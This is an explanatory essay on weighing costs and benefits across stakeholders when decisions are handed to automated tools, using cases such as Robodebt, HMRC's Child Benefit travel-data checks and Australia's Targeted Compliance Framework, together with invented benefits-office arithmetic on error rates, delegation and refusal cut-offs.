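# Weighing costs and benefits across stakeholders when handing decisions to automated tools

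## What is being decided when a decision is handed to a tool

Public agencies, banks and hospitals increasingly let software decide individual cases or advise the person who decides them. For example, a program may determine whether a family qualifies for food benefits, or flag loan applications that deserve a second look. The organisation buying the program usually wants quicker and cheaper decisions, and often hopes for better ones too. But most of the people affected by the decisions are outside the organisation, and the harm to them can outweigh the money it saves. Weighing costs and benefits across stakeholders means comparing all those gains and losses before deciding how much to hand over.

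Whoever weighs the costs and benefits has to decide how much authority the tool gets, whose gains and losses count, and what the people around the tool must still do. These decisions depend on each other. An office can tolerate far more errors from a tool that only sorts files into piles than from one that sends out refusal letters. How much checking is justified depends on whether the office counts only its own losses or the claimants' as well.

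People still make choices when a process looks mechanical. Meyer (2024), in *Doing AI*, describes algorithmic decision support (software whose output informs a decision) as a chain of human choices: which decisions to use it for, how to produce the output, and what to do with the results. Meyer also distinguishes the software's accuracy, which is how often its output matches the truth, from its value, which depends on how much it improves decisions and what that improvement is worth to the organisation and its stakeholders.

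### The tool and its authority

A *tool* here means any automated system that makes or recommends a decision, from a short list of fixed rules to an AI agent, which is a program that carries out a multi-step task by itself. One example is a program that recommends approving or denying benefit claims. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* is nearly as broad, covering everything from deterministic rules to generative AI, as long as the system assists or replaces human judgment. It leaves out a program that merely enforces an age limit written into a regulation, because that takes no judgment. Such a program still counts as a tool here, because it can turn away an eligible person if the date of birth on file is wrong.

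A tool need not be clever to do damage. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax records with the incomes that welfare recipients had reported, and the discrepancies often led to debt notices. Staff had formal responsibility for checking the notices. Many processed them without proper review, because their targets put volume ahead of accuracy, according to the EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). (The EDPS is the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data.)

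*Decision authority* is the power to settle a case so that the outcome takes effect. An officer who can stop a payment has this authority, but a program that only moves the file to the top of the officer's pile does not. Other arrangements fall between these two. Under the Canadian guide, a decision is fully automated when the system makes it alone, and partially automated when the system contributes to it, for example with a score, a summary or an intermediate ruling. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a model with little decision authority for Universal Credit, a working-age benefit. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, the model helps choose which claims staff will review, and staff make every decision on those claims.

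A person's signature on a decision does not prove that the person made it. *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), draft guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, addresses this by treating a decision as solely automated if it has no meaningful human involvement.

Delegation transfers more than authority. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a paper on AI agents that pass work to one another and to people, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) count responsibility and accountability among the things transferred. In a benefits office, the practical question is who answers the letter from a person the tool turned down.

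### Stakeholders, errors and costs

A *stakeholder* is anyone who gains or loses from how the decision is made, including people with no say in it, such as a claimant's child.

Officers and tools make two kinds of error, and these hurt different people. A *wrongful refusal* denies payment to someone who is entitled to it, such as a mother on a low income who gets nothing because someone typed her wages in wrongly. A *wrongful payment* goes to someone who is not entitled to it, such as a family that moves abroad and keeps receiving child benefit.

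Official statistics sometimes combine the two directions of error. The federal payment error rate for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income American households buy food, adds the dollars a state overpays to the dollars it underpays and divides the total by all the benefits it issues (Chohlas-Wood, *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, 2026). A state can therefore lower its rate while underpaying more families, if its overpayments fall by more than its underpayments rise. According to Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026), states with a rate of 6% or above will have to pay part of the benefit bill from October 2027, and states are spending millions of dollars on untested AI systems to catch mistakes before the money goes out.

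*Expected cost* puts both errors on one scale. It is the sum of each possible error's cost times its probability, plus the cost of handling the case. If an officer spends £40 of working time on a claim and has a one-in-ten chance of wrongly paying out £1,000, the expected cost is £100 plus £40, or £140.

### What the people still do

*Human review* means that a person checks the tool's output in a case and has the power to change it. For example, an officer might read the tool's refusal, ring the claimant about a missing payslip and reverse the decision. The EDPS similarly defines human oversight as a person monitoring the system, evaluating its decisions and being able to intervene.

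The *catch rate* is the share of a tool's errors that human reviewers correct. If a tool makes 100 errors and reviewers correct 60, the catch rate is 60%.

People who plan a review scheme often have to guess what share of errors reviewers will correct. Chohlas-Wood simulated a scheme in which an AI system flags possible mistakes by caseworkers and an experienced colleague checks each flag before any money goes out. The errors there are made by people rather than a tool, but the same arithmetic applies. The assumptions are that a flag takes 5 minutes to check, that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors they look at, and that the AI flags only 80% of the errors it could in principle detect. Even if reviewers checked every flag, they would correct about 64% of the detectable errors, and none of those that leave no trace in the file, such as income from a job the applicant never mentioned.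 An office that has people review only some of a tool's decisions has the same problem, because errors in the files nobody opens go uncorrected.

### An invented benefits office

This example and its figures are invented. A benefits office decides 100,000 claims a year, 80,000 from people who are entitled to the benefit and 20,000 from people who are not. Officers now decide all the claims, and the office is considering a tool that could do the same job.

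| | Officers | Tool |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of handling one case | £40 | £2 |
| Share of entitled people wrongly refused | 5% | 6% |
| Share of other claimants wrongly paid | 10% | 4% |
| Wrongful refusals in a year | 4,000 | 4,800 |
| Wrongful payments in a year | 2,000 | 800 |
| All errors in a year | 6,000 | 5,600 |

A wrongful refusal costs the claimant £1,500 and the office £200. A wrongful payment costs the office £1,000.

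The tool gets 94.4% of claims right and the officers 94%, but their mix of errors is quite different. The tool refuses 800 more entitled people than the officers do and pays 1,200 fewer people who are not entitled.

A real office would have trouble filling in the table, especially the row for wrongful refusals. The audits behind the SNAP error rate sample households that receive benefits, so they leave out families the state wrongly turned away.

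The US Department of Veterans Affairs uses a tool called Automated Decision Support to gather and summarise medical records for disability claims, which staff then decide. According to KSL's *As Veterans Affairs expands automation, it commits more errors on veterans' claims*, the department counted more than 66,000 errors in collecting evidence in fiscal year 2021, just before it introduced the tool, and more than 329,000 in fiscal year 2026. It records these errors only when a veteran appeals. The department denies that the tool is causing errors and attributes the rise to the number of appeals of this kind, which quadrupled between 2020 and 2026. More appeals cannot fully explain the rise, because the share of reviewed decisions sent back for reconsideration also grew, from about 23% to 35%. But the error rates are not known separately for the tool and for staff, as they are in the invented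 office, so it is unclear how much of the rise comes from the tool.

### What the figures leave out

The table has no row for waiting time. If the tool decides in minutes what takes an officer weeks, the table leaves out a benefit to claimants and makes the tool look worse than it is.

Most Americans who appeal against a refusal of Social Security disability benefits wait more than a year for a final decision. *Social Security Disability* (2020), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, found that in fiscal years 2014 to 2019 about 48,000 applicants, or 1.3%, filed for bankruptcy while they waited. In fiscal years 2008 to 2019, 109,725 applicants, or 1.2%, died before they received a final decision. The wait did not necessarily cause these bankruptcies and deaths, since people who apply for disability benefits are often already ill and short of money.

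Waiting may also harm applicants more gradually. *Does Delay Cause Decay?* (2011), a study of applicants to the same programme, starts from the premise that their ability to find work may deteriorate while they are out of the labour force seeking benefits. For applicants who are eventually refused, this period averages 10 months. In the invented office, though, the 800 extra people whom the tool wrongly refuses may have to appeal, and their wait could get longer.

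The calculation also leaves out staff who lose work, which makes the tool look better than it should. Much of the £38 that the office saves on each case is staff pay. Masur and Posner, in *Regulation, Unemployment, and Cost-Benefit Analysis*, put the cost of unemployment at possibly more than $100,000 per worker. Their estimate concerns jobs lost to government regulation, but losing a job to software may cost a worker much the same. In *Does Regulation Kill Jobs?*, Posner points out that US agencies had never counted this cost. He suggests this is because standard economic models assume that the worker just gets another job, so society as a whole loses nothing. If the invented office moved its officers to other useful work, the omission would be small.

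The table also treats every error as a separate event with a fixed cost. Officers' mistakes do tend to be separate, because different people make them for different reasons. But a tool's mistakes can share one cause and happen in the same month, as a British case shows.

In August 2025 HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, began using travel records on a large scale to find people who had moved abroad and were still drawing Child Benefit. In a pilot the year before, experienced staff had first checked payroll records for signs that the person was still working in Britain. The full rollout had to rely on temporary staff, and HMRC moved the check to the end of the process because it judged it too complicated for them. It then opened 23,794 enquiries, suspending payments at the start of each. The records made some people in Northern Ireland look like emigrants because they had flown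 out but come home through Ireland, across the land border.

The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) reports that HMRC estimated gross savings of £60 million and had to handle over 22,500 calls from claimants. More than 8,000 eligible people had their payments suspended without warning, according to the Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud*.

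Multiplying 4,800 refusals by a fixed sum leaves out the jammed phone lines and the damage to public trust, which again mostly makes the tool look better than it is. A tool with fixed rules will also repeat a wrong refusal if the facts are the same, whereas a claimant whom one officer wrongly refuses may reapply and get a different officer. Writers on "algorithmic monoculture", the use of one algorithm for all decisions of a certain type, worry that it could shut the same people out repeatedly. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) examines that worry and warns against accepting it because of a quick analogy with farming.

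However, when many errors share a cause, one repair can fix a lot of them, whereas unrelated mistakes by officers would have to be found one at a time. HMRC brought back a simpler payroll check within weeks, and by its own account it had automatically restored payments to around 40% of the eligible claimants by mid-November.

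## Degrees of decision authority

HMRC used the same kind of travel records in its Child Benefit pilot and the full rollout, but moving the payroll check to the end changed how much could happen to a claimant before a person looked at the file.

An organisation that hands decisions to a tool can choose how much authority to give it. It can automate some parts of a decision and leave the rest to staff, make it easy or hard for a person to step in, and let the tool decide only certain kinds of case.

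### Four stages of a decision

A widely used scheme comes from human factors engineering, the study of how people work with machines. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting on the choice. A designer can automate each stage to a higher or lower level. In a benefits office the extremes might look like this:

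| Stage | Little automation | Full automation |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering | The claimant posts payslips and an officer files them | The tool pulls wages from payroll records |
| Analysing | An officer adds up the household's income | The tool computes the income |
| Choosing | An officer approves or refuses the claim | The tool approves or refuses it |
| Acting | An officer releases the payment or writes the letter | The payment or letter goes out by itself |

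For the choosing stage, the paper uses a ten-level scale that goes back to Sheridan and Verplank. At the lowest level the computer gives no help, and at the highest it acts without regard to the person. Two adjacent levels near the middle look almost alike. At one, the computer suggests an option and carries it out if the person approves. At the next, it goes ahead unless the person objects within a limited time.

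These two levels have different results when staff fall behind. The invented office's tool refuses 24,000 claims a year, 4,800 from people who are entitled and 19,200 from people who are not. Suppose officers read only half of these refusals. If each refusal needs approval, the other 12,000 claimants are left waiting for an answer. If each refusal goes out unless someone objects, those 12,000 claimants get letters that no officer has read, and about 2,400 of them are entitled to the money.

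Even when a tool automates only the early stages and a person still decides, errors in the file can lead to the wrong decision. If the tool misses a payslip, the officer may apply the rules correctly and still refuse someone who is entitled. The errors that the US Department of Veterans Affairs counted were of this kind. Parasuraman and colleagues also warn that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. For example, an officer who no longer has to ring claimants for documents won't hear in passing that someone has just lost a job.

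### In, on and over the loop

Organisations often describe a person's role in an automated decision as in, on or out of the loop. *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Agency Costs, and Institution-Based Trust* (Dowding and Taylor, 2024) takes its definitions of these terms from earlier work by Ivanov. A person is *in the loop* when the algorithm recommends and the person decides, and *on the loop* when the algorithm decides and the person can override it. People are *out of the loop* when nobody can override the algorithm in an individual case.

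*Over the loop* has no settled meaning, and some people use it as another name for *on the loop*. Here it means that a person sets the tool's limits and watches the totals, without seeing individual cases.

Totals can obscure wrong decisions. The invented office's officers refuse 22,000 claims a year, 4,000 of them wrongly, and the tool refuses 24,000. A manager over the loop would see refusals rise by 2,000 but could not tell from that number that 1,200 of the extra refusals are correct and 800 are wrong.

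The office can also grant authority case by case. It might let the tool approve claims but send every refusal to an officer. The tool would settle 76,000 claims and officers 24,000. If each of these 24,000 takes an officer as long as a fresh claim, handling would cost £1.16 million a year, compared with £4 million with officers alone and £200,000 with the tool alone. An officer would consider every claim before it was refused. But all 800 of the tool's wrongful payments would still go through, and officers would probably add a few more by reversing correct refusals.

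All these labels describe what the person is supposed to do. An officer who signs refusals without opening the files is formally in the loop, but the tool in effect makes the decisions.

### Formal and real authority

The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, define *formal authority* as the right to decide and *real authority* as effective control over the decision. Shareholders, for instance, have formal authority over a company's board but often have little control over what it does.

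Their model has a principal (the boss) and an agent (the subordinate), who both look into a set of possible projects. The principal has probability *E* of finding out which project suits her best, and the agent has probability *e* of finding out which suits him best. Her favourite project is worth *B* to her, and his is worth α*B* to her on average, where α, between 0 and 1, measures how closely their interests agree.

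Suppose the principal has formal authority. If she is informed, she picks her favourite. If she is not, she accepts whatever the agent proposes, since a blind choice would probably be worse. Leaving aside the cost of finding out, she can expect *EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*. Now suppose the agent has formal authority. He picks his own favourite if he is informed and otherwise takes her suggestion, so she can expect *e*α*B* + (1 − *e*)*EB*. Subtracting the second amount from the first gives:

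*E* × *e* × (1 − α) × *B*

If we hold fixed what the principal and the agent each know, the right to decide is worth something to the principal only when both know the case and they want different things. Aghion and Tirole mainly study how authority changes the effort each side puts into learning about the case, but even the result with knowledge held fixed has consequences for an office that uses an automated tool.

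The tool always has an answer, so *e* is 1. Suppose the officers who sign its 24,000 refusals have time to check one in ten properly, so *E* is 0.1. Their power to overrule the tool can then affect only 2,400 refusals. The tool has real authority over the other 21,600, and if officers choose which ones to check at random, about 4,320 of those go to entitled people. A new rule stressing that officers are free to disagree with the tool would change neither number, but doubling their time would let them check twice as many refusals.

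In this model, rubber-stamping is a sensible response to ignorance. Aghion and Tirole show that it becomes more likely when the principal is overloaded or the decision is urgent. They also note that a principal who knows little about a case can sometimes use her formal authority to get information, by withholding approval until the agent has ruled out a harmful option. An officer could do the same by declining to sign any refusal that arrives without the payslip it is based on.

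What they call *contingent delegation* lies between keeping authority and giving it up. The agent goes ahead without approval, and the principal can step in afterwards, at a cost. She does so only when she has more at stake than the cost of intervening. This is close to being on the loop, but her choice leaves out losses to people outside the arrangement. If reopening a case cost the invented office £300, the office would have no financial reason to correct a wrongful refusal that costs it £200, even though the refusal costs the claimant £1,500.

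### When to hand over the decision

A principal who knows less than the agent can also keep the decision and ask for advice. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, compares this with delegating and finds that delegating is better as long as the conflict of aims is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty. An agent with different aims will slant the advice, and because the principal expects this and discounts it, some of the agent's knowledge is lost. Delegation uses all of that knowledge, but the decision then reflects the agent's aims.

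Suppose a claimant is due some amount between £0 and £1,000, and the office considers every amount equally likely. An assessor knows the right amount but always sets it £100 too low. If the office decides alone, its best guess is £500, with a root-mean-square error of about £289. If it lets the assessor decide, the error is £100. Delegating is more accurate as long as the assessor's error is below about £289. If the office knew less, so that the amount could be anything up to £2,000, this limit would rise to about £577.

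Asking the assessor for advice does not solve the problem. An assessor who expects the office to add £100 back can report an even lower figure, so the office gets a rough indication at best.

Most software, unlike the assessor, gives the same figure whether or not anyone can override it, so an office that has measured the £100 slant can add it back. Dowding and Taylor likewise assume that the algorithms they discuss pursue set objectives and cannot form or conceal preferences of their own, which is a safer assumption for fixed rules than for a recent AI agent. Dessein also finds that keeping a veto usually leaves the principal worse off unless the conflict of aims is extreme. That finding depends on how an agent responds to the veto, so it is a weak reason to give up the power to overrule a program that does not respond.

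A tool's "aims" come from the people who built it. Dowding and Taylor mention unintended biases and design choices that favour commercial interests over the user's. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, looks at organisations that buy access to a large language model to support decisions. They can design their own prompts and workflows, but they cannot change the values the vendor trained into the model. Park calls this stacked delegation because the organisation delegates to a system whose limits someone else has set.

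Park gave several models 20 scenarios with two options each and changed the circumstances to see whether their recommendations would switch. Meta's Llama was tested both before and after alignment, the training that steers a model towards values such as safety and honesty. The aligned version was much less able to switch. Leading commercial models were about as rigid or more so, but the evidence is indirect because their vendors do not release the unaligned versions. In ranking tasks, alignment also changed which stakeholders the model favoured.

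Some rigidity is welcome in a benefits office, because nobody wants a tool that departs from the rules in response to a well-phrased letter. Park recognises this and points out that the constraints that prevent harmful recommendations also rule out some legitimate ones. In practice, the office may be unable to tell which of the tool's behaviours it chose and which came with the product. A manager who signs off the tool's shortlist of options has formal authority over the choice, but the tool may already have largely determined the outcome.

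### The cancelled payments of Australian job seekers

In Australia, software kept cancelling unemployed people's income support after the law had given that decision to officials. Recipients must complete tasks such as searching for jobs and attending appointments. Since 2018 the authorities have enforced this through the Targeted Compliance Framework, which runs on a largely automated computer system. People who repeatedly fail to do their tasks enter a penalty zone, where a third failure without a reasonable excuse can lead to cancellation. People whose support is cancelled lose four weeks of payments and have to apply again.

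Until April 2022, the law required the authorities to impose the penalty in such a case. Parliament then changed *must* to *may*, so an official who rejected a person's excuse also had to consider whether cancelling the payment was an appropriate response. For example, the person might have missed a morning appointment but turned up later the same day.

The software did not change when officials gained their new discretion. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), officials judged the excuse and, if they rejected it, recorded the failure in the system, which then cancelled the payment automatically. The system had no step for using the discretion, and officials did not separately consider whether to use it. The Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) reports that the authorities made 985 unlawful cancellations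 in this way between 8 April 2022 and 4 July 2024, affecting 964 people.

Under the four-stage scheme, the system's classification did not change in April 2022, because people still judged the excuse and the software still carried out the cancellation. But the software gained decision authority without any change to its code, because it had been applying a penalty that the law required and was now making a choice that the law had given to officials.

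The law attributes computer decisions to the Secretary who heads the employment department, so every cancellation was formally the Secretary's decision. In practice, the outcome depended on how people had set up the system years earlier. The policy team believed that the department's lawyers knew how the automation worked, while the lawyers believed that the policy team understood what the new wording implied.

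It is hard to say how much harm the missing step did, because an official with a real choice might still have cancelled many of these payments. By 1 December 2025, 604 people had received about A$873,000 in compensation, an average of about A$1,445 each. First Nations people made up 46% of those affected, compared with an average of 16% of people using the employment service. Of those affected, 24% had a recorded vulnerability, such as mental illness or homelessness, which an official might have taken into account.

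The department has since brought back penalties it had paused. The Antipoverty Centre's *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (2026) reports that they returned on 26 October 2026 and that more than 80,000 payments were cancelled under these rules in a single year before the pause. That is far more than the 985 decisions the Ombudsman found unlawful, so a similar fault could now affect many more people. Welfare groups had warned that legal concerns remained unresolved, according to The Point's *Centrelink penalties resume amid warnings of unlawful payment cancellations and inadequate safeguards* (2026).

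### Software that fixes the order of reasoning

Software can also gain real authority while a person makes every decision. In the United States, examiners who make the first decision on a Social Security disability claim must use the Electronic Claims Analysis Tool (eCAT). *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* (Talbert, 2026) describes how eCAT leads them through a series of screens and required fields. Regulations set the five steps of the evaluation, but eCAT determines the order in which examiners consider the evidence and the options they see at each point.

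It also generates the official explanation of the decision, which judges read if the claimant appeals. If the screens have no place to enter a line of reasoning, that reasoning does not appear in the explanation, so a judge has no reason to ask about it and the claimant cannot challenge it. In the invented office, a menu of income types with no option for irregular work could have the same effect, even if officers decided all 100,000 claims.

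The Social Security Administration once reconfigured its eCAT software, without amending the regulation, so that examiners could no longer mistakenly use a particular rule to direct their decisions. Talbert argues that such a change can work like a new regulation, which US agencies must normally announce and open to public comment. The agency could reply that the software only organises the work, and a change that prevents mistakes probably helps some claimants. Talbert does not report how many disability claims came out differently.

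In a related case, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that detains migrants, removed "release" from the recommendations its risk assessment software could make. One study that Talbert cites estimated that the change halved releases. Talbert acknowledges that this is stronger evidence than the eCAT example, because ICE removed an outcome altogether, whereas eCAT only shapes how examiners reach one.

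### How organisations choose a degree

Few organisations would have the resources to examine every decision in this much detail. It is quicker to group decisions by what is at stake, whether a mistake can be undone and how many cases there are, and then set a degree of automation for each group.

*Designing Decision Rights for AI*, a 2026 study from MIT CISR, a business research centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, sorts decisions by ambiguity (how clearly the data determine the answer) and risk (the consequences of getting it wrong). A low-risk decision is reversible and has little impact if wrong. The study draws on 30 interviews with 27 executives at nine companies in telecommunications, finance, manufacturing and law. Its main example is One NZ, a New Zealand telecommunications company that had more than fifty AI agents in operation in early 2026.

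| Type of decision | Ambiguity | Risk | Who does what | Example at One NZ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Low | Low | AI acts, a person monitors patterns | Selecting customers for a marketing campaign |
| Consequential | Low | High | AI acts within set limits, people handle exceptions | Upgrading a customer's plan |
| Exploratory | High | Low | AI proposes, people choose and revise | Drafting campaign ideas |
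| Strategic | High | High | People decide, AI analyses | Balancing demand and capacity in the network |

At One NZ, marketing teams check the customer lists that an agent draws up, and may give it more freedom as they gain confidence in it. In customer service, management used the rule that the company must never get a price wrong to decide which interactions to automate and which needed a person. The company tries new agents on small groups of customers first, and every agent has a named owner who is responsible for its results.

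These are sensible precautions, but the study provides little evidence that the sorting leads to better decisions. It relies on what executives said, and One NZ approved some of the material about itself. The reported results are mostly about speed and volume. For instance, creating a customer list takes 60% less time, and agents resolve more than 60% of the questions customers ask in the company's app.

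Volume affects both the savings and the damage, although it is not one of the two dimensions. The invented office saves £3.8 million a year in handling costs because it has 100,000 claims. With 1,000 claims it would save £38,000, which might not cover the cost of the tool, and extra wrongful refusals would fall from 800 a year to 8.

Whether a mistake can be undone depends on whose perspective one takes. The office can reverse a wrongful refusal and pay the arrears, but this does not undo an eviction that happened in the meantime.

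Sorting decisions by risk raises the same difficulty. MIT CISR's summary says that mapping decisions helps companies make explicit who bears the consequences, but the scheme measures risk by financial, operational or reputational impact and has no place to record who suffers it. Aghion and Tirole find that principals should delegate decisions that matter little to the principal and a great deal to the agent, which leaves out claimants, who are neither principal nor agent. Dowding and Taylor use the term *algorithmic externalities* for harms to people who have no say in whether or how an organisation uses an algorithm, but they set these aside to concentrate on harms to the users themselves.

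Counting the claimant's loss can change whether an office automates the refusal of benefit claims under clear rules. In the hypothetical office, a wrong refusal costs the office £200 and the claimant £1,500. If the press takes no interest, a manager who counts only the office's loss could reasonably class refusals as routine and automate them. Counting both losses raises the cost to £1,700, and the decision then looks consequential, with people handling the exceptions.

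## Comparing a tool with a person by expected cost

Classing refusals as consequential is a reason for care, but the office still has to compare the tool with the officers directly to find out whether the tool would decide worse, and whether the officers' decisions are worth an extra £3.8 million a year in handling costs.

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, propose a simple criterion for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures, when either can miss a real failure or raise a false alarm. The criterion uses the probability of each mistake for the person and for the machine, the costs and benefits of wrong and right decisions, and the prior probability of a failure, meaning how common failures are before anyone has looked. The costs, benefits and prior probability do not depend on who decides; for example, a missed failure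 does the same damage whoever missed it.

In a benefits office, the failure to detect is a claim from someone who is not entitled. A miss is a wrongful payment and a false alarm is a wrongful refusal. The office also pays for the work of deciding, so its expected cost per case is:

*p* × *a* × *R* + (1 − *p*) × *b* × *P* + *h*

- *p* is the share of claimants who are entitled
- *a* is the share of entitled claimants who get a wrongful refusal
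- *R* is the cost of one wrongful refusal
- *b* is the share of other claimants who get a wrongful payment
- *P* is the cost of one wrongful payment
- *h* is the cost of handling a case

Right decisions add nothing, because *R* and *P* already measure how much worse an error is than the right decision would have been. With the invented office's figures, where *p* is 0.8, the costs to the office are:

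| | Officers | Tool |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals | 0.8 × 0.05 × £200 = £8.00 | 0.8 × 0.06 × £200 = £9.60 |
| Wrongful payments | 0.2 × 0.10 × £1,000 = £20.00 | 0.2 × 0.04 × £1,000 = £8.00 |
| Handling | £40.00 | £2.00 |
| Cost per case | £68.00 | £19.60 |
| Cost of 100,000 cases | £6.8 million | £1.96 million |

These totals are the *organisation's account*, which covers only the costs and benefits to the organisation choosing the tool. They exclude the claimants' losses.

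### Which figures matter

The tool saves the office £48.40 a case. Cheaper handling saves £38 and fewer wrongful payments save £12, but extra wrongful refusals cost £1.60. The tool would cost less even if the officers worked for nothing, because their errors alone cost £28 a case.

Another way to test the result is to change one figure at a time and see when the officers become cheaper.

| Figure | Assumed value | Officers are cheaper if it is |
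|---|---|---|
| Tool's handling cost | £2 | above £50.40 |
| Tool's rate of wrongful refusals | 6% | above 36.25% |
| Tool's rate of wrongful payments | 4% | above 28.2% |
| Office's cost of a wrongful refusal | £200 | above £6,250 |
| Office's cost of a wrongful payment | £1,000 | never |
| Share of claimants who are entitled | 80% | never |

By the office's own figures, then, its expected costs would be lower with a tool that turned away 29,000 of the 80,000 entitled people every year. Measuring the tool's refusal rate more precisely would waste the office's money, since no plausible result would change its choice. It would do better to ask whether £200 is the right amount to count for each wrongful refusal.

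The share of entitled claimants seems not to matter in the table only because the handling costs are so far apart. If handling cost the same for the tool and the officers, the tool's advantage would be £60 − £62*p* a case, which disappears once more than about 97% of claimants are entitled. Above that share, there are so few wrongful payments to prevent that preventing them no longer makes up for the tool's harsher treatment of entitled people. A tool with the same error rates can therefore be better than officers at one office and worse at another.

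### When to refuse a single claim

The tool's error rates are partly a choice. Many tools estimate the probability that a claim is valid, and someone sets the cut-off below which the claim is refused. Lowering the cut-off reduces wrongful refusals but increases wrongful payments.

Suppose the probability that a particular claimant is entitled is *q*. Refusing the claim costs *R* if the claimant is entitled, so its expected cost is *qR*. Paying costs *P* if the claimant is not entitled, so its expected cost is (1 − *q*)*P*. Refusing is cheaper when *qR* is less than (1 − *q*)*P*, which rearranges to:

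*q* < *P* / (*P* + *R*)

The cut-off depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so doubling both leaves it unchanged. The office's cut-off is £1,000 / £1,200, or about 83%, so it would refuse a claimant with a 75% chance of being entitled. Since only 80% of all claimants are entitled, an office that knew nothing about individual claims would lose less by refusing everyone (£160 a case) than by paying everyone (£200 a case).

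People with other costs in mind want other cut-offs:

| Whose costs | *R* | *P* | Refuse below |
|---|---|---|---|
| The office | £200 | £1,000 | 83% |
| A charity that adds the claimant's loss | £1,700 | £1,000 | 37% |
| A minister who dreads headlines about fraud | £200 | £5,000 | 96% |

Even if the charity, the office and the minister all agreed that a claimant has a 60% chance of being entitled, the charity would still pay the claim and the other two would refuse it. More data about the claimant might change that estimate, but it wouldn't settle their disagreement about costs.

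Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI in criminal courts, likewise call the choice of cut-off a normative matter rather than an empirical one. They attribute some of the differences between judges to which error each judge prefers. Stricter judges would rather jail some people who would not have offended than release some who will commit crimes, while more lenient judges prefer the opposite error.

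They also warn against judging a tool by its accuracy. If fewer than 5% of arrestees reoffend, a model that never predicts reoffending is right more than 95% of the time. Accuracy gives both kinds of error equal weight, which amounts to a 50% cut-off that hardly anyone in the table above would choose.

How well the cut-off works depends on how accurate the tool's probabilities are. Of the claims a tool rates 70% likely to be valid, about 70% should turn out to be valid, a property statisticians call calibration. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, very few studies of the risk tools used in courts report calibration.

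### Prediction and judgment

A tool can supply *q*, but *R* and *P* must come from elsewhere. *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) makes this distinction more generally, between prediction and judgment. *Prediction* provides information about the state of the world, such as whether a card payment is fraudulent. *Judgment*, in the paper's narrow sense, is working out what each action is worth in each state.

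A bank that knew for certain whether a payment was fraudulent would need very little judgment, because it would approve the legitimate payments and refuse the rest. When it is unsure, it also has to know how much it loses by refusing an honest customer and how much by letting a fraud through.

In their basic model, perfect prediction has no value without judgment. Someone chooses between a safe action with a known payoff and a risky one whose payoff is high in some states and low in others, and on average no better than the safe one. A prediction reveals the state, but without judgment the person can't tell whether the risky action has a high payoff in that state, and so sticks with the safe one. This is an extreme case, since real offices have at least a rough idea of how serious their errors are, but it explains how an organisation can buy a very accurate tool and go on making the same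 decisions.

Prediction also saves effort on judgment, because people need to work out the payoffs only for the situation that has arisen. Agrawal and colleagues leave open who should do this. When software reads a scan, they ask whether the radiologist or someone later in the chain is the best person to weigh up a biopsy. The same question arises in a benefits office, where an officer, a manager or a parliament could decide how much harm a wrongful refusal does, and they would probably disagree.

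The chapter assumes that only people can exercise judgment. That is harder to accept now that a language model will suggest a figure for *R* or recommend refusing the claim. But if the office relies on the model for this, the cost ratio becomes one more value set by the product instead of by the office.

A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, shows how much can depend on the ratio. Judges there decide whether to release arrested people on a signature or demand cash bail. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,891 cases in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* In a random half of them, the judge saw a recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score based on age and criminal history. Seeing it did not significantly improve the judges' decisions.

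They then compared the judge alone with the score alone. The two errors were demanding cash from someone who would not have been arrested again, and releasing someone who was arrested again. They tried every cost ratio of the first error to the second from 0.01 to 100, instead of choosing one. The judge did better whenever an unnecessary demand for cash was at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new arrest. At lower ratios the data could not show which did better, and the score did not come out ahead at any ratio.

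In an earlier version of the paper, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) give corresponding ratios of 1.63 for missed court dates and 0.35 for new violent crime. Reporting these ratios lets readers with different values find their own answers.

The same version includes the instructions given to Llama 3, a language model that also decided the cases. They were to release the person if the risk of unnecessary incarceration was "too high", and to require cash if the risk of crime or a missed court date was "too high". The instructions didn't define "too high", so the cost ratio was left to the model, which turned out harsher than the judge. Llama 3 is far behind current models, and a newer one might well predict better, but it would still need to be given a cost ratio or choose one itself.

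### Outcomes that nobody sees

The formula requires error rates, which are often hard to measure because the decisions determine which outcomes people can observe. A court learns whether a released defendant returns for trial, but not whether a jailed defendant would have. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem.

Testing a tool only on claims that officers paid can make it look much more accurate than it is. Suppose the invented office tests its tool on the 78,000 claims that officers paid last year, because audits have established which of those were valid. The tool refuses 2,000 of the 76,000 valid ones, an error rate of 2.6%. The officers' error rate is 5%, because they refused 4,000 of all 80,000 valid claims, but the test leaves those 4,000 out. If the tool would refuse 2,800 of them too, perhaps because missing paperwork leads both officers and software to refuse valid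 claims, its true error rate is 4,800 out of 80,000, or 6%.

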